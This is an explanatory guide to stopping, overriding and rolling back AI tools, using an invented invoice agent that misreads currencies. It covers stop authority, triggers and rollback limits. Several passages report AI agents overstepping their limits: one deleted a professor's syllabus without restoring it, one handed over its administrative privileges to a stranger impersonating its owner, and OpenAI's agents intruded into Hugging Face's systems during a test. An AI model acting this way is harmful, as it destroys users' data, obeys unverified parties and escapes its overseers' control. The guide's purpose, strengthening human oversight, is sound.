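# Escalation and rollback procedures for AI tools

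## What stopping, overriding and rolling back an AI tool mean

An escalation and rollback procedure is an organisation's written instructions for when one of its AI tools goes wrong. The instructions cover who may stop the tool, when they must do so, and how they find and repair the damage. The example used from here on is invented. A software company sells a tool that reads suppliers' invoices and works out what the customer owes in US dollars. Version 13 did this correctly, but version 14 reads some foreign-currency amounts as dollars. An invoice for 90,000 Mexican pesos, worth $5,000 at 18 pesos to the dollar, comes out as $90,000. The fault can also cause underpayment. An invoice for £10,000, worth $13,000 at $1.30 to the pound, comes out as $10,000, and the supplier gets $3,000 too little. Dollar invoices and some foreign ones still come out right, so a quick look at the day's work may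 not reveal the fault.

Two companies, also invented, use the tool. At Alder, it suggests an amount to a clerk, who decides what to enter in the ledger (the company's book of accounts) and what to pay. At Birch, the same tool has access to the ledger, the bank and the mail system. It posts the ledger entry, pays the supplier and emails them to announce the payment. The software company is usually called the *provider*, and Alder and Birch are called *deployers*, organisations that use the system in their own work.

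### Advice, action and the case in between

Alder has an *advisory tool*, an AI system whose output is information or a recommendation that a person acts on or ignores. Birch has an *agent*, an AI system that takes actions itself through software tools, such as editing records, sending messages or making payments. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It uses "agent" only for language-model systems that carry out multi-step plans with observable side effects, and excludes plain chat.

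The difference lies in what the deployer lets the tool do, and the underlying model may be identical. *AI's kill switch*, a Gulf News opinion piece on emergency shutdowns, uses the same kind of software as an example and distinguishes checking an invoice from having the authority to pay it.

It matters because the errors end up in different places. A wrong figure at Alder has no effect until a clerk relies on it. One clerk may have caught the $90,000, another may have paid it, and a third may have copied it into next quarter's budget, so Alder has to ask each clerk what they did with it. Birch has nobody to ask, but it has a ledger entry to correct, a payment to recover and an email to retract.

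Some tools fall between the two. Suppose Alder changes a setting so that every suggested amount posts to the ledger at five o'clock unless a clerk has altered it. The screen looks the same as before, but doing nothing now has an effect. The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight of high-risk systems, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, comes close to covering this case. It requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output, particularly with systems that give recommendations for people to decide on. With the five o'clock setting, though, nobody has to decide anything. The clerk may have checked an unaltered amount and agreed with it, or may never have looked at it. For the purposes of a procedure, such a tool belongs with the agents, and anyone who halts it has to deal with the recommendations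 already waiting to post.

### Override, stop and escalation

An *override* is a person's decision to replace or disregard one output or action of an AI tool while the tool keeps running. For example, a clerk at Alder sees that the tool has entered $90,000 for a supplier who normally bills about $5,000, and types in the right amount. The tool may still make the same error on the next peso invoice.

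A *stop* halts the tool, or part of what it can do, for all the cases it handles. Birch could halt everything, only payments, or only the handling of foreign invoices. Article 14 of the EU AI Act treats overriding and stopping separately. Overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output in a particular situation, and also to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. These duties cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which an ordinary invoice tool is unlikely to be, but the distinction is useful for other tools too.

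An override can hide the fault it corrects. If twenty clerks each fix a figure and say nothing, Alder's twenty invoices will be correct, but nobody in charge will know the tool is broken. This is why problems also need *escalation*, which means passing them to a person with more authority or knowledge within a set time. The clerk who corrects the amount and tells the accounts manager within the hour has both overridden and escalated, but the tool keeps running until somebody stops it.

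The phrase "kill switch" usually refers to halting an AI system itself. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. Alder's stop ends only Alder's own use of one tool and doesn't affect the provider's other customers, including Birch.

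### Three things that can go back

Stopping an AI tool prevents new errors but doesn't repair the ones it has already made. To repair those, people use *rollback*, which means returning a record, a system or the tool itself to an earlier state. But "we've rolled it back" can refer to the tool's version, the agent's memory or the outside world, and a manager who hears it may assume all three were restored.

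To roll back the version, Birch removes version 14 and reinstalls version 13, so the software reads pesos correctly again. This changes how the tool will handle the next invoice but doesn't correct the invoices that version 14 has already handled.

An agent also has a memory and a working context, which hold the instructions and messages of the current task, notes from earlier tasks and a list of what remains to be done. *Quine* (2026), a paper on running agents as ordinary operating-system processes, calls this "mental state" and includes beliefs, plans, rejected hypotheses and learned constraints in it. Reinstalling an old version of the software may leave all of this unchanged. While version 14 was running, Birch's agent may have saved a note that a certain Mexican supplier bills in dollars. Version 13 could then read the note and repeat the mistake, even though its software works correctly.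 *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry stored information from one task to the next, describes the general risk that an old summary can override new evidence and a stored preference can determine the settings of a later action without anyone noticing. Birch therefore has to roll back the memory too. Zhai and colleagues consider this the easy part, because an agent's context is only data and the operator can always cut it off at an earlier point.

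*Safe to Resume?* (2026), which models what happens when an operator restores an agent from a saved copy, calls everything else the "outside world", including payment systems, mailboxes, databases and remote services. In Birch's case, this includes a wrong ledger entry, $90,000 in a supplier's account and an email in the supplier's inbox.

Restoring the version and the memory leaves all of that unchanged. Restoring means writing an earlier copy over the present one. Birch can do this with the software and the agent's memory, but the bank's records are on the bank's machines. The agent changed those records by sending an instruction, and reloading its memory sends no instruction to the bank. It removes the agent's own trace of having paid. Birch does control its ledger, but that too stays as it is until someone restores it separately. A cleverer agent would not help. As Zhai and colleagues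 put it, a better planner cannot unsend a delivered email. Alder is in the same position, except that a clerk sent the payments there.

When nobcan restore the earlier state, people can take a *compensating action*, a new action that makes up for one that cannot be erased. For example, Birch asks the supplier to send back $85,000 and emails a correction. Database researchers worked out the logic of such repairs in the 1980s, under the name "sagas". Some actions can be undone more fully than others, and for a few even compensation fails.

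Rolling back one part of a system but not another leaves the two inconsistent. If Birch restores its agent's memory to its 9 a.m. state after the bank has made a payment at 10 a.m., the agent's list will show the paid invoice as unpaid. *Safe to Resume?* describes the general problem that parts of a restored system may date from different moments. If Birch instead restores the ledger but not the memory, the agent will continue to treat deleted entries as present. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that such retained claims may be stale. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing what agents change, concludes that any system for this purpose has to cover local and remote state and keep both consistent with the agent's context. Wiping the memory is a crude way to achieve that consistency, since it also discards whatever the agent learned from the failure. *Quine* instead calls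 for "rollback without amnesia", in which the memory and the environment can be revised separately.

Products differ in what they can roll back. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a menu from which the user can restore the code, the conversation, or both. Restoring the code reverses edits the agent made with its file-editing tools, but not changes it made to files by running shell commands, and it normally misses changes made outside the session. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, a single saved copy in the company's app-building product includes the project files, the conversation, the agent's memory and connected databases. Restoring that copy cannot undo effects beyond the product's reach, such as an email already sent to a stranger.

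Repairing damage done by an AI tool may require a service separate from the tool. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that William Baude, of the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes. He returned from lunch to a message that it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes, and had not restored them. He recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service, without changing the agent's version or memory.

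Little research covers the harder kind of rollback, which is undoing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works for their survey and found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27. That count includes reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an outside effect, and they judge the last to be even rarer. The survey maps a research field without claiming to be complete, so the count is poor evidence of what commercial products can do. It does suggest that a deployer should ask whether a tool supports the kind of rollback they need, rather than assume it does.

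### The order of the steps

An operating procedure is a written account of who does what, in what order and by when, in a situation the organisation expects to face. People write it beforehand because a payment agent, for example, may keep paying while they argue about who is allowed to stop it. Some of what they will need, such as a copy of the ledger from before the fault, also can't be made afterwards.

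Public bodies give much the same advice. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies, tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, in a passage that ASIS International quotes. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary risk framework from the US standards institute, calls for organisations to assign responsibility to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that departs from its intended use, and for staff to follow and document response and recovery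 processes.

NIST adds that its actions are not necessarily an ordered set of steps. The steps below are in order because each depends on the one before it.

| Step | What happens at Birch | What it hands to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A clerk sees a $90,000 payment against a peso invoice | One documented case, with the invoice, the amount and the time |
| Escalate | The clerk takes the case to the accounts manager | A named person who has the facts and must decide |
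| Stop | The manager halts the agent's postings, payments and emails | A fixed end to the period of faulty work, and a list of unfinished tasks |
| Find | Staff search for everything the fault changed or influenced | A list of affected records, decisions and messages |
| Repair | Staff restore what they can and compensate for the rest | A note of what they did about each item, including the ones they could not fix |
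| Check | Someone who did not make the repairs compares them with the original invoices | Confirmed repairs, with the failures sent back |
| Restart | Birch brings back a version that it has tested and formally named as the one to return to | A working tool, and people watching it for the next fault |

The stop comes before the search because a running tool keeps producing work, so any list of that work is soon out of date. Once the stop has taken full effect, Birch can state the *exposure window*, the time from the first faulty output or action to that moment, and search the work done in that time. The restart comes after the check because an agent that returns to a ledger full of wrong entries will treat them as correct and base further work on them.

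The steps will not always happen in this order. If the person who notices the fault already has the right to stop the tool, they should do so before escalating. A check may turn up a kind of invoice that nobody thought to search for, and staff then have to return to the finding step. The effort each step takes also differs between the companies. Alder can stop its tool in a moment because the tool only makes suggestions on a screen and doesn't pay anyone, but its search may take weeks of asking clerks which figures they believed.

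## Who may override or stop the tool

Suppose the clerk at Birch notices the $90,000 payment at half past five on a Friday. The accounts manager has gone home, the agent has forty more invoices in its queue, and nobody has told the clerk whether they may switch it off. A written procedure settles this by giving someone *stop authority*, the right to stop the tool without asking anyone first. The right should belong to a role, such as "accounts clerk", rather than a named person, because people go on holiday and change jobs.

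Overriding a figure, stopping the tool and restarting it are separate decisions, and the procedure must name who may take each one. It must also list deputies, the hours each role covers, and the people who must be told about a stop. If Birch's agent pays suppliers at night and nobody on duty may stop it, Birch has no effective way to stop it during those hours, even if the software has a stop function. Birch can put someone on call or run the agent only while staff are there.

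One possible allocation for the two companies looks like this. The financial controller is the manager who answers for the accuracy of the accounts.

| Decision | Alder, where the tool suggests amounts | Birch, where the agent posts and pays |
|---|---|---|
| Override one item | The clerk handling the invoice | Any accounts clerk, until the payment has left |
| Stop the tool | Any accounts clerk | Any accounts clerk, or the IT engineer on call |
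| Cover and deputies | Office hours, since nobody reads suggestions at night | Clerks from 8 to 6, the engineer at other times, and a second engineer if the first doesn't answer |
| Who must be told | The accounts manager, the other clerks and the provider | The same people, and the treasurer who runs the bank account |
| Restart the tool | The financial controller or a named deputy | The financial controller or a named deputy |

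Alder's other clerks are on the list because they may be about to rely on a wrong figure. Birch's clerks can override a payment only while it is still waiting. Once the bank has sent the money, changing the amount is a repair. This allocation lets the clerk who saw the $90,000 stop the agent before telling the accounts manager.

### Many people to stop it, few to restart it

In the table, every clerk may stop the tool but only the controller and a deputy may restart it, because a wrong stop usually does less harm than a wrong restart. If a clerk stops a tool that was working, the company does some hours of work by hand and the controller can reverse the decision the same day. If someone restarts a tool that is still faulty, it goes on making bad payments while everyone believes it has been fixed. The decisions also require different knowledge. One odd invoice is enough to justify a pause,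 but the person restarting the tool has to know whether the fault is gone.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how dangerous machines are halted, describes the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. China's regulator grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the American regulator followed on 13 March, both within days of a second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. The American regulator lifted its ban in November 2020, but only for aircraft that had received specified corrections. Railways gave more people the power to stop a train. The Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898 required drivers, guards and gatekeepers to carry detonators, small charges clipped to the rail that exploded under a passing wheel. A driver who heard one had to stop, no matter who had put it there.

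One objection to letting many people stop the tool is that they will stop it needlessly. If a needless stop costs Birch $1,500 in clerks' time and late-payment charges, 56 of them would still cost less than one unrecoverable overpayment of $85,000. But most suppliers return money they weren't owed. If Birch eventually lost only a tenth of the overpayment, or $8,500, five needless stops would cost less than the loss and six would cost more. On the last day of the month, when a stop might delay hundreds of payments and cost $10,000, even one needless stop would cost more than that loss. The case for wide authority is therefore good on an ordinary day and weaker at month's end, and Birch could reasonably have a different rule for each.

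In some settings, stopping is itself dangerous, so the law limits who may order it. A refinery holds hot material under pressure, and an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. On current trains, Perez explains, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations now alerts the driver, who may continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely.

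An invoice agent has a mild form of this problem, since stopping it in the middle of a payment run may leave the ledger inconsistent with the bank's records. If the software allows it, Birch could let any clerk prevent the agent from starting new payments, but let only the engineer stop it partway through one. At a minimum, the procedure should not give the twelve clerks a switch they can't use safely.

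People also misuse stops on purpose. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Railways fine the culprits and leave the alarms in place. Washington's transit authority, fearing pranksters, kept quiet about the stop buttons on its escalators. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. An office can deal with misuse more easily than a station can, because it can record which clerk pressed the button.

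The record is useful only if the system verifies that the user is really the clerk. Perez cites a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the orders of a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. The clerks at Birch therefore need a way to stop the agent through a control outside it that checks the user's identity, rather than by typing "stop" into its chat window.

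### When the tool's owner holds the switch

Many companies give a software product an *owner*, a manager who answers for its results. Suppose the owner at Birch brought the agent in, promised to halve the cost of handling invoices, and reports every month on the share of invoices that no person had to touch. Stopping the agent would lower that share, so even an honest owner may find reasons to wait until Monday. One wrong amount might be the supplier's typing error, and the provider may already be working on a fix. Such reasons are sometimes correct, which makes it harder for the owner to notice that the monthly report is influencing their judgment.

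The companies that build AI models have the same conflict of interest. Perez points out that they design the tests of their own models, interpret the results and have a financial interest in keeping the models running. Laws often leave them to judge whether they have crossed the threshold that requires them to act. He wants outside evaluators to have an enforceable right to inspect the models and contest the findings.

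A company can take a simpler approach with its own tools by removing only some of the owner's powers. The owner should be able to stop the tool like anyone else. They should hear about every stop, and the controller should ask for their opinion, because they probably understand the tool best. But they should not be able to cancel another person's stop or approve the restart.

Giving someone else the authority to restart the tool creates a smaller conflict, because a manager who is blamed for errors but not for delays has an incentive to leave it off. The financial controller is a fairly good choice because they answer for late payments as well as wrong ones. If the owner is also the controller, as may happen in a small firm, a director or the outside accountant could countersign the restart.

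### What the provider and the deployer can each stop

Only the software company can stop the tool at both Alder and Birch, by withdrawing version 14 from all its customers. It also has the code, so it can find out which other customers have the fault, but Birch is likely to see a wrong payment first. A sound arrangement lets both the software company and Birch stop the tool, and someone at each has to know whom to call at the other.

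The EU AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems along the same line. The provider must supply the stop button described in Article 14(4)(e). Under Article 26(5), a deployer with reason to think that using the system according to its instructions presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay. Under Article 20(1), a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate.

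These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. A company can still adopt the same division if the duties do not cover its tool.

The Act requires the provider to supply a stop button but doesn't specify which of the deployer's staff may press it or on what evidence, so the procedure can't take those rules from the Act. Perez also doubts that deployers can judge the risk well. The provider writes the instructions, and the deployer usually can't inspect the model.

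The duties can also pass to another company. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, legally becomes the provider, even if another firm still runs the underlying model. The duty to act may then fall on the company less able to stop the system.

Contracts have to fill these gaps. Birch's contract with the software company should include a telephone number that someone answers on a Friday evening, a time limit for the answer, and a promise to warn Birch when another customer reports a fault. It should also state whether the company may switch the tool off from its side and how much notice it must give.

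In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. A deployer can lose a tool this way even though nobody in the company ordered or expected the stop. Someone at Birch should be responsible for receiving news of such a stop and moving the invoices to the clerks.

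### Standards and other laws

The NIST framework comes closer to what a company needs. MANAGE 2.4, its item on deactivating a system, calls for responsibilities to be "assigned and understood". Understanding matters because a clerk who has never seen the procedure cannot use their authority in practice. NIST also wants roles and lines of communication to be documented and clear to individuals and teams. It is revising the framework, so the numbering and wording may change.

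Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage their AI systems, contains guidance. A comparison published by NIST, based on the standard's final draft, matches MANAGE 2.4 with four clauses of the annex, which cover design processes, technical documentation, information for users and intended use. According to Perez's summary, the clause on technical documentation (B.6.2.7) mentions a rollback plan and ways of turning features off, and the clause on information for users (B.8.2) mentions telling users how and when to override the system. Clause B.9.3 treats human authority to override the system's decisions as an objective of oversight. This guidance is advisory and doesn't require that anyone be able to stop the system. A company could document thoroughly how to turn its system off without having decided who may do so.

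Perez examined forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI, and found that only seven contain, in binding form, a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a requirement to build in the capacity for one. Three of those seven apply to a system in operation, and the others to such things as the provision of a service or a customer's licence to use the system.

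Korea's law on "intelligent informatization" lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnam's law on AI requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets the state demand suspension or recall when necessary. Under the EU AI Act, regulators can force a system off the market, but no public authority may press the stop button that Article 14 requires.

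Perez's count leaves out laws on existing activities that now happen to use AI, such as vehicle codes, and he accepts that his list is probably incomplete. A bank or hospital may well have a duty to stop a system under the rules of its own sector. Still, he found no instrument that fully sets out how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when they may resume, so a company that wants such rules has to write its own.

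Perez also argues that none of the safety frameworks published by frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, provides for halting a model that is already running. He bases this on the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In his account, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in some circumstances, Google DeepMind may withhold a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and OpenAI commits to halting further development at a critical level of capability. These measures mostly apply to models that customers do not have yet.

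His own evidence suggests that the claim is slightly too strong. He records that Anthropic also says in its policy that it is ready to consider pausing deployment, which could include a model already in use. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models go further and undertake to restrict, withdraw or recall a model when its systemic risks are not acceptable. The events of June 2026 also show that a developer can withdraw a running model whether or not its framework provides for it. The narrower claim that these policies contain no worked-out procedure for stopping a model in service still holds, so Birch can't treat them as a substitute for its own procedure.

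### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez studied what happens in practice using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify 1,400 incidents. Each model worked from the catalogue's summary and up to eight reports per incident, without seeing the other's answers. He fixed the classification instructions beforehand and resolved disagreements through rules and his own review. He then dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

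In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was going on. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it. Most of the 241 stops depended on somebody having the authority to decide. Private organisations such as the developer decided on 76 of them, government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms and cloud companies cut off another 34 systems. The remaining 32 were technical cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to the popular idea of a kill switch.

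Perez also examined what was missing in the 972 cases without a stop. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not in place, because legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. For agents the pattern reversed, with authority missing in 5 cases and technology in 30.

The database contains only reported incidents, so it leaves out cases where a clerk quietly stops a tool before it does any harm. The true share of faults that somebody stops may therefore be much higher than 20%. In 80% of cases, the two models gave the same answer about what had stopped the system, but they gave the same answer about whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Corrected for chance, agreement on feasibility was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 273 of the 972 cases, one model answered that a stop had been available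 but unused, and the other that it had been merely possible.

Many of the 506 cases also result from a coding rule. Perez classed deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as lacking legal authority by definition, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the cases. The number therefore largely reflects the state of the law on fabricated media.

The reversal among agents is based on only 35 incidents. Of the 30 that lacked technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 robots and 6 software agents. These incidents include cases as different as a car that fails to detect a lorry and a payment agent that an engineer can disconnect.

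The study is hard to apply to Alder and Birch for a more basic reason, because it uses "legal authority" to mean a law that permits or compels somebody to stop a system. Alder has the legal right to switch off its own tool, but its clerk may lack Alder's permission to do so, which the study did not measure. The nearest category is the 340 stops that were available but unused, which includes disputed cases where an operator could have switched off its own system but had no duty to. This category suggests, but does not prove, that companies can have both a switch and the right to use it and still leave the system running.

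### Whether people use the power they have

Other machines provide better evidence of this. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, and this one was marked. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee pressed it, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents can't show that the campaign worked, but riders had the same button and the same right to press it both times.

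Training doesn't solve the problem either. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, and they have the authority and skill to do it. Yet according to a 2017 report for the Flight Safety Foundation that Perez cites, they abandon only about 3% of such approaches. Perhaps they continue because most of these landings end well. A clerk who has let several odd amounts through without complaint may reason the same way.

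People also explain away a warning when it resembles a nuisance they already know. In 2014, the control room at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, received high-pressure alarms, which staff attributed to a long-standing problem with condensate in the pipes. The cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. At Birch, a clerk who has seen many harmless currency queries could easily mistake the $90,000 for another one.

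The research Perez reviews finds that people overseeing an automated system defer to it when it is wrong and override it when it is right. Their attention also declines when they monitor something that rarely needs them, such as a payment agent. In one of the reviewed studies, Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot perform the checks the policies rely on.

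If that is right, letting twelve clerks stop the agent produces fewer than twelve effective safeguards. It could even make each clerk less likely to act, if they all assume a colleague will. A study of security-camera footage in several countries offers some evidence against this worry. It found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. But a street fight is much easier to recognise than a peso invoice that the agent has read as dollars. Birch can guard against this by letting every clerk stop the agent while making one named clerk on each shift responsible for doing so.

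The named clerk also has to believe that stopping the agent is safe for them. If the first person to halt it by mistake is reprimanded, the others will learn to wait for the manager, and authority at Birch will again be narrow in practice, even though the written procedure hasn't changed. The rule should therefore protect anyone who stops the tool for an honest reason, even if the tool turns out to be working. Birch could also have each clerk use the control once in training, so that nobody has to find it for the first time during a fault.

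Finally, the control has to respond visibly. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage on a London Underground train at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but they saw little or no response and the doors stayed shut, so about thirteen people, including children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track. A clerk who presses a button and sees nothing change may also do something rash, such as deleting the queue or pulling out a cable. The screen should confirm that the request arrived, show whether the agent is still working, and name the person now handling it.

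## What triggers escalation and how a case moves up

A clerk who is allowed to stop the tool also needs to know when to stop it. A *trigger* is a stated event or measured threshold that obliges someone to escalate or stop. Without one, each clerk decides alone whether $90,000 looks odd enough to report to the manager. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business on emergency procedures for agents, lists undefined triggers as a common mistake because operators lose time debating whether to step in.

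### Events, complaints, checks and warnings

Some events should trigger escalation the first time they happen, however well the tool performs on average. Harm to a person is one. Another is Birch's agent changing a supplier's bank details, which it has no permission to do, because a restriction has failed and nobody knows what else the agent can now do. The IT engineer will usually see such an event first, through an alert from the software that controls the agent's access. This kind of trigger misses anything that nobody thought to forbid. Birch allows the agent to pay suppliers, so a $90,000 payment to a real supplier would not set it off. It also raises false alarms when the list of permitted actions is out of date, for example when the agent pays a supplier that Birch approved only that morning.

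A complaint reaches whoever opens the accounts mailbox, who may know nothing about the tool. Suppliers are also more likely to report underpayments than overpayments. The British supplier who got $10,000 for a £10,000 invoice will write within days, but the Mexican supplier who was overpaid with $90,000 may not. Many complaints have nothing to do with the tool, since suppliers also dispute discounts and late fees. Birch could therefore require a clerk to compare every disputed amount with the original invoice on the same day, and to escalate if the tool misread it. If the agent also answers suppliers' emails, Birch must send disputes to a person, or the agent may reply to the only people who have noticed its mistake.

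Outsiders can notice a fault well before the company responsible does. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A clerk at Birch likewise doesn't need to know the cause of a fault to stop the harm.

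A failed check is a mismatch between the tool's work and something the company already knows. How useful a check is depends on what the company compares. At the end of each day, Birch's bookkeeper compares the ledger with the bank statement. That check would miss the currency fault because both records would show $90,000, the amount the agent posted and paid. A comparison with the purchase order, which gives the price Birch agreed to pay, would catch it. Exchange rates move between the order and the invoice, so the check needs some tolerance to avoid constant false alarms. A tolerance of 5% would still catch the British invoice, which the agent underpaid by 23%.

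The provider can see patterns across customers that no single customer could. But its warning may come only after another customer has lost money and the provider has investigated. The warning may also concern a feature Birch doesn't use, and people stop reading notices when many of them are irrelevant. Birch should have the notices sent to a role with stop authority, rather than to whoever signed the contract. If a notice names the version Birch uses and a kind of invoice it handles, the recipient should stop that part of the work until Birch has tested the tool on its own invoices.

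### The override rate at Alder

Alder can also track how often its clerks override the tool. Suppose it handles 4,000 invoices a month, 240 of them in foreign currencies, and clerks normally override 2% of the tool's suggestions. After version 14 arrives, they override the suggestions on 60 foreign-currency invoices, or 25%. They still override about 2% of the suggestions on the other 3,760, or 75 invoices, so the overall rate rises to about 3.4% (135 of 4,000).

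If Alder sets its alarm at 5% of all invoices, it will never go off. A statistician with the whole month's figures would notice the fault, because 135 overrides is far more than the usual 80, but by then the tool would have been wrong for a month. The daily figures are too noisy to help, because the fault raises the expected number of overrides from four a day to about seven, and Alder would see seven or more on one normal day in nine.

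Alder therefore needs to count overrides separately for each group of invoices that could go wrong together. Suppose it counts foreign-currency invoices in batches of 20. If each has a 2% chance of an override, the chance of exactly *k* overrides in a batch is C(20, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(20 − *k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* invoices out of 20. Adding the chances for *k* = 5 through 20 gives about 4 in 100,000, so five overrides in a batch are almost certainly not due to chance.

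Such a strict threshold delays the alarm. At the faulty rate of 25%, a batch contains five or more overrides only 59% of the time, so Alder could easily miss the fault in the first batch. With a threshold of three, the first batch would set off the alarm 91% of the time. About 7 in 1,000 normal batches would also reach three. Alder fills twelve batches a month, so it could expect about one false alarm a year, which is acceptable for a tool that can be paused with little disruption. If Alder watched thirty groups of this size, it could expect about thirty false alarms a year.

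These figures assume that overrides are independent, which is often untrue. One supplier changing its invoice layout may cause five overrides in an afternoon. More seriously, the rate counts only the errors that clerks catch. If they trust the tool too much, the rate will stay at 2% while the tool gets worse. A falling rate may mean that the tool has improved or that the clerks have stopped reading its suggestions. Alder can find out which by occasionally showing clerks a suggestion it knows to be wrong and counting how many correct it, while making sure that nobody pays the wrong amount.

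### What replaces the clerks at Birch

No clerk reviews each amount at Birch, so the agent's work produces no override rate. Birch has to create its own signal, and ready-made thresholds may not help. AWS gives two examples of when to switch to manual work: an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes and a complete outage of 5 minutes. These suit an agent that has broken down, which version 14 hasn't. If it misreads a quarter of Birch's foreign invoices, and Birch has the same mix of invoices as Alder, only 1.5% of all Birch's payments are wrong, and the software reports none of them as errors.

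One replacement is to have a person compare a sample of payments with the original invoices every day. If the checker draws five payments at random, they have about a 7% chance of finding a wrong one that day. If they draw all five from the foreign invoices, the chance is 76%, rising to 94% over two days. But Birch would have to suspect the foreign invoices already, so the checker should also take a few from every other group.

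Sampling finds an error only after Birch has paid, so Birch also needs an automatic check before payment. It could hold any payment of more than five times what the supplier usually bills. This would stop the $90,000 payment, but not the underpayment to the British supplier, and it would also hold some invoices that really are large. The purchase-order check would catch both errors. Whichever check Birch uses must read the invoice independently, because a check that takes its amount from version 14 will approve version 14's mistakes.

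Birch can also keep fifty old invoices with known correct amounts and run them through a copy of the agent that has no connection to the bank. Birch should do this before accepting an update and regularly afterwards. The set must include invoices in pesos and pounds, and somebody has to add an example whenever a new kind of error appears.

### Whether to stop before checking

When an alarm goes off, someone has to choose between stopping the tool at once and checking first. The rule is to stop at once if

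*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *L* is the harm avoided by stopping now instead of after checking, and *C* is the cost of the stop. Suppose that stopping Birch's agent on a Friday evening costs $2,000, including the engineer's call-out, and that payments sent during the check could do $50,000 of harm. The threshold is then 2,000 ÷ 50,000, or 4%. Birch should stop the agent even if 24 of every 25 such alarms are false.

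The rule sets the threshold for stopping slightly too high. If the alarm is real, Birch will have to stop the agent after the check anyway and pay the $2,000 then. Stopping early adds a cost only when the alarm is false, so the exact condition is *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*. This lowers the threshold to 3.8%, a difference too small to matter here.

*p* is easy to get wrong. Suppose Birch's checker finds three wrong amounts in 20 foreign payments, when 2% are normally wrong. A sound version of the tool produces a result at least this bad only 7 times in 1,000. The chance that the alarm is real also depends on how common faulty versions are, so it isn't simply 99.3%. If 1 batch in 1,000 comes from a faulty version, then 100,000 batches include 100 faulty ones, of which about 91 set off the alarm. The other 99,900 produce about 706 false alarms, so only 91 of the 797 alarms, or 11%, are real.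 Birch should still stop, even though the alarm is probably false, because 11% is well above 4%.

Birch has no good source for the 1 in 1,000 figure. A new user has no history, and the figure is surely too low on the day after an update. *L* is just as uncertain. If suppliers return nine-tenths of what they weren't owed, *L* falls to $5,000 and the threshold rises to 40%. If a clerk can check the invoice in five minutes and the agent will make no payments for an hour, *L* is close to zero and the clerk should check first. At the end of the month, when a stop could cost $10,000, the threshold is 20% even with *L* at $50,000. An average can also hide a small chance of a ruinous loss.

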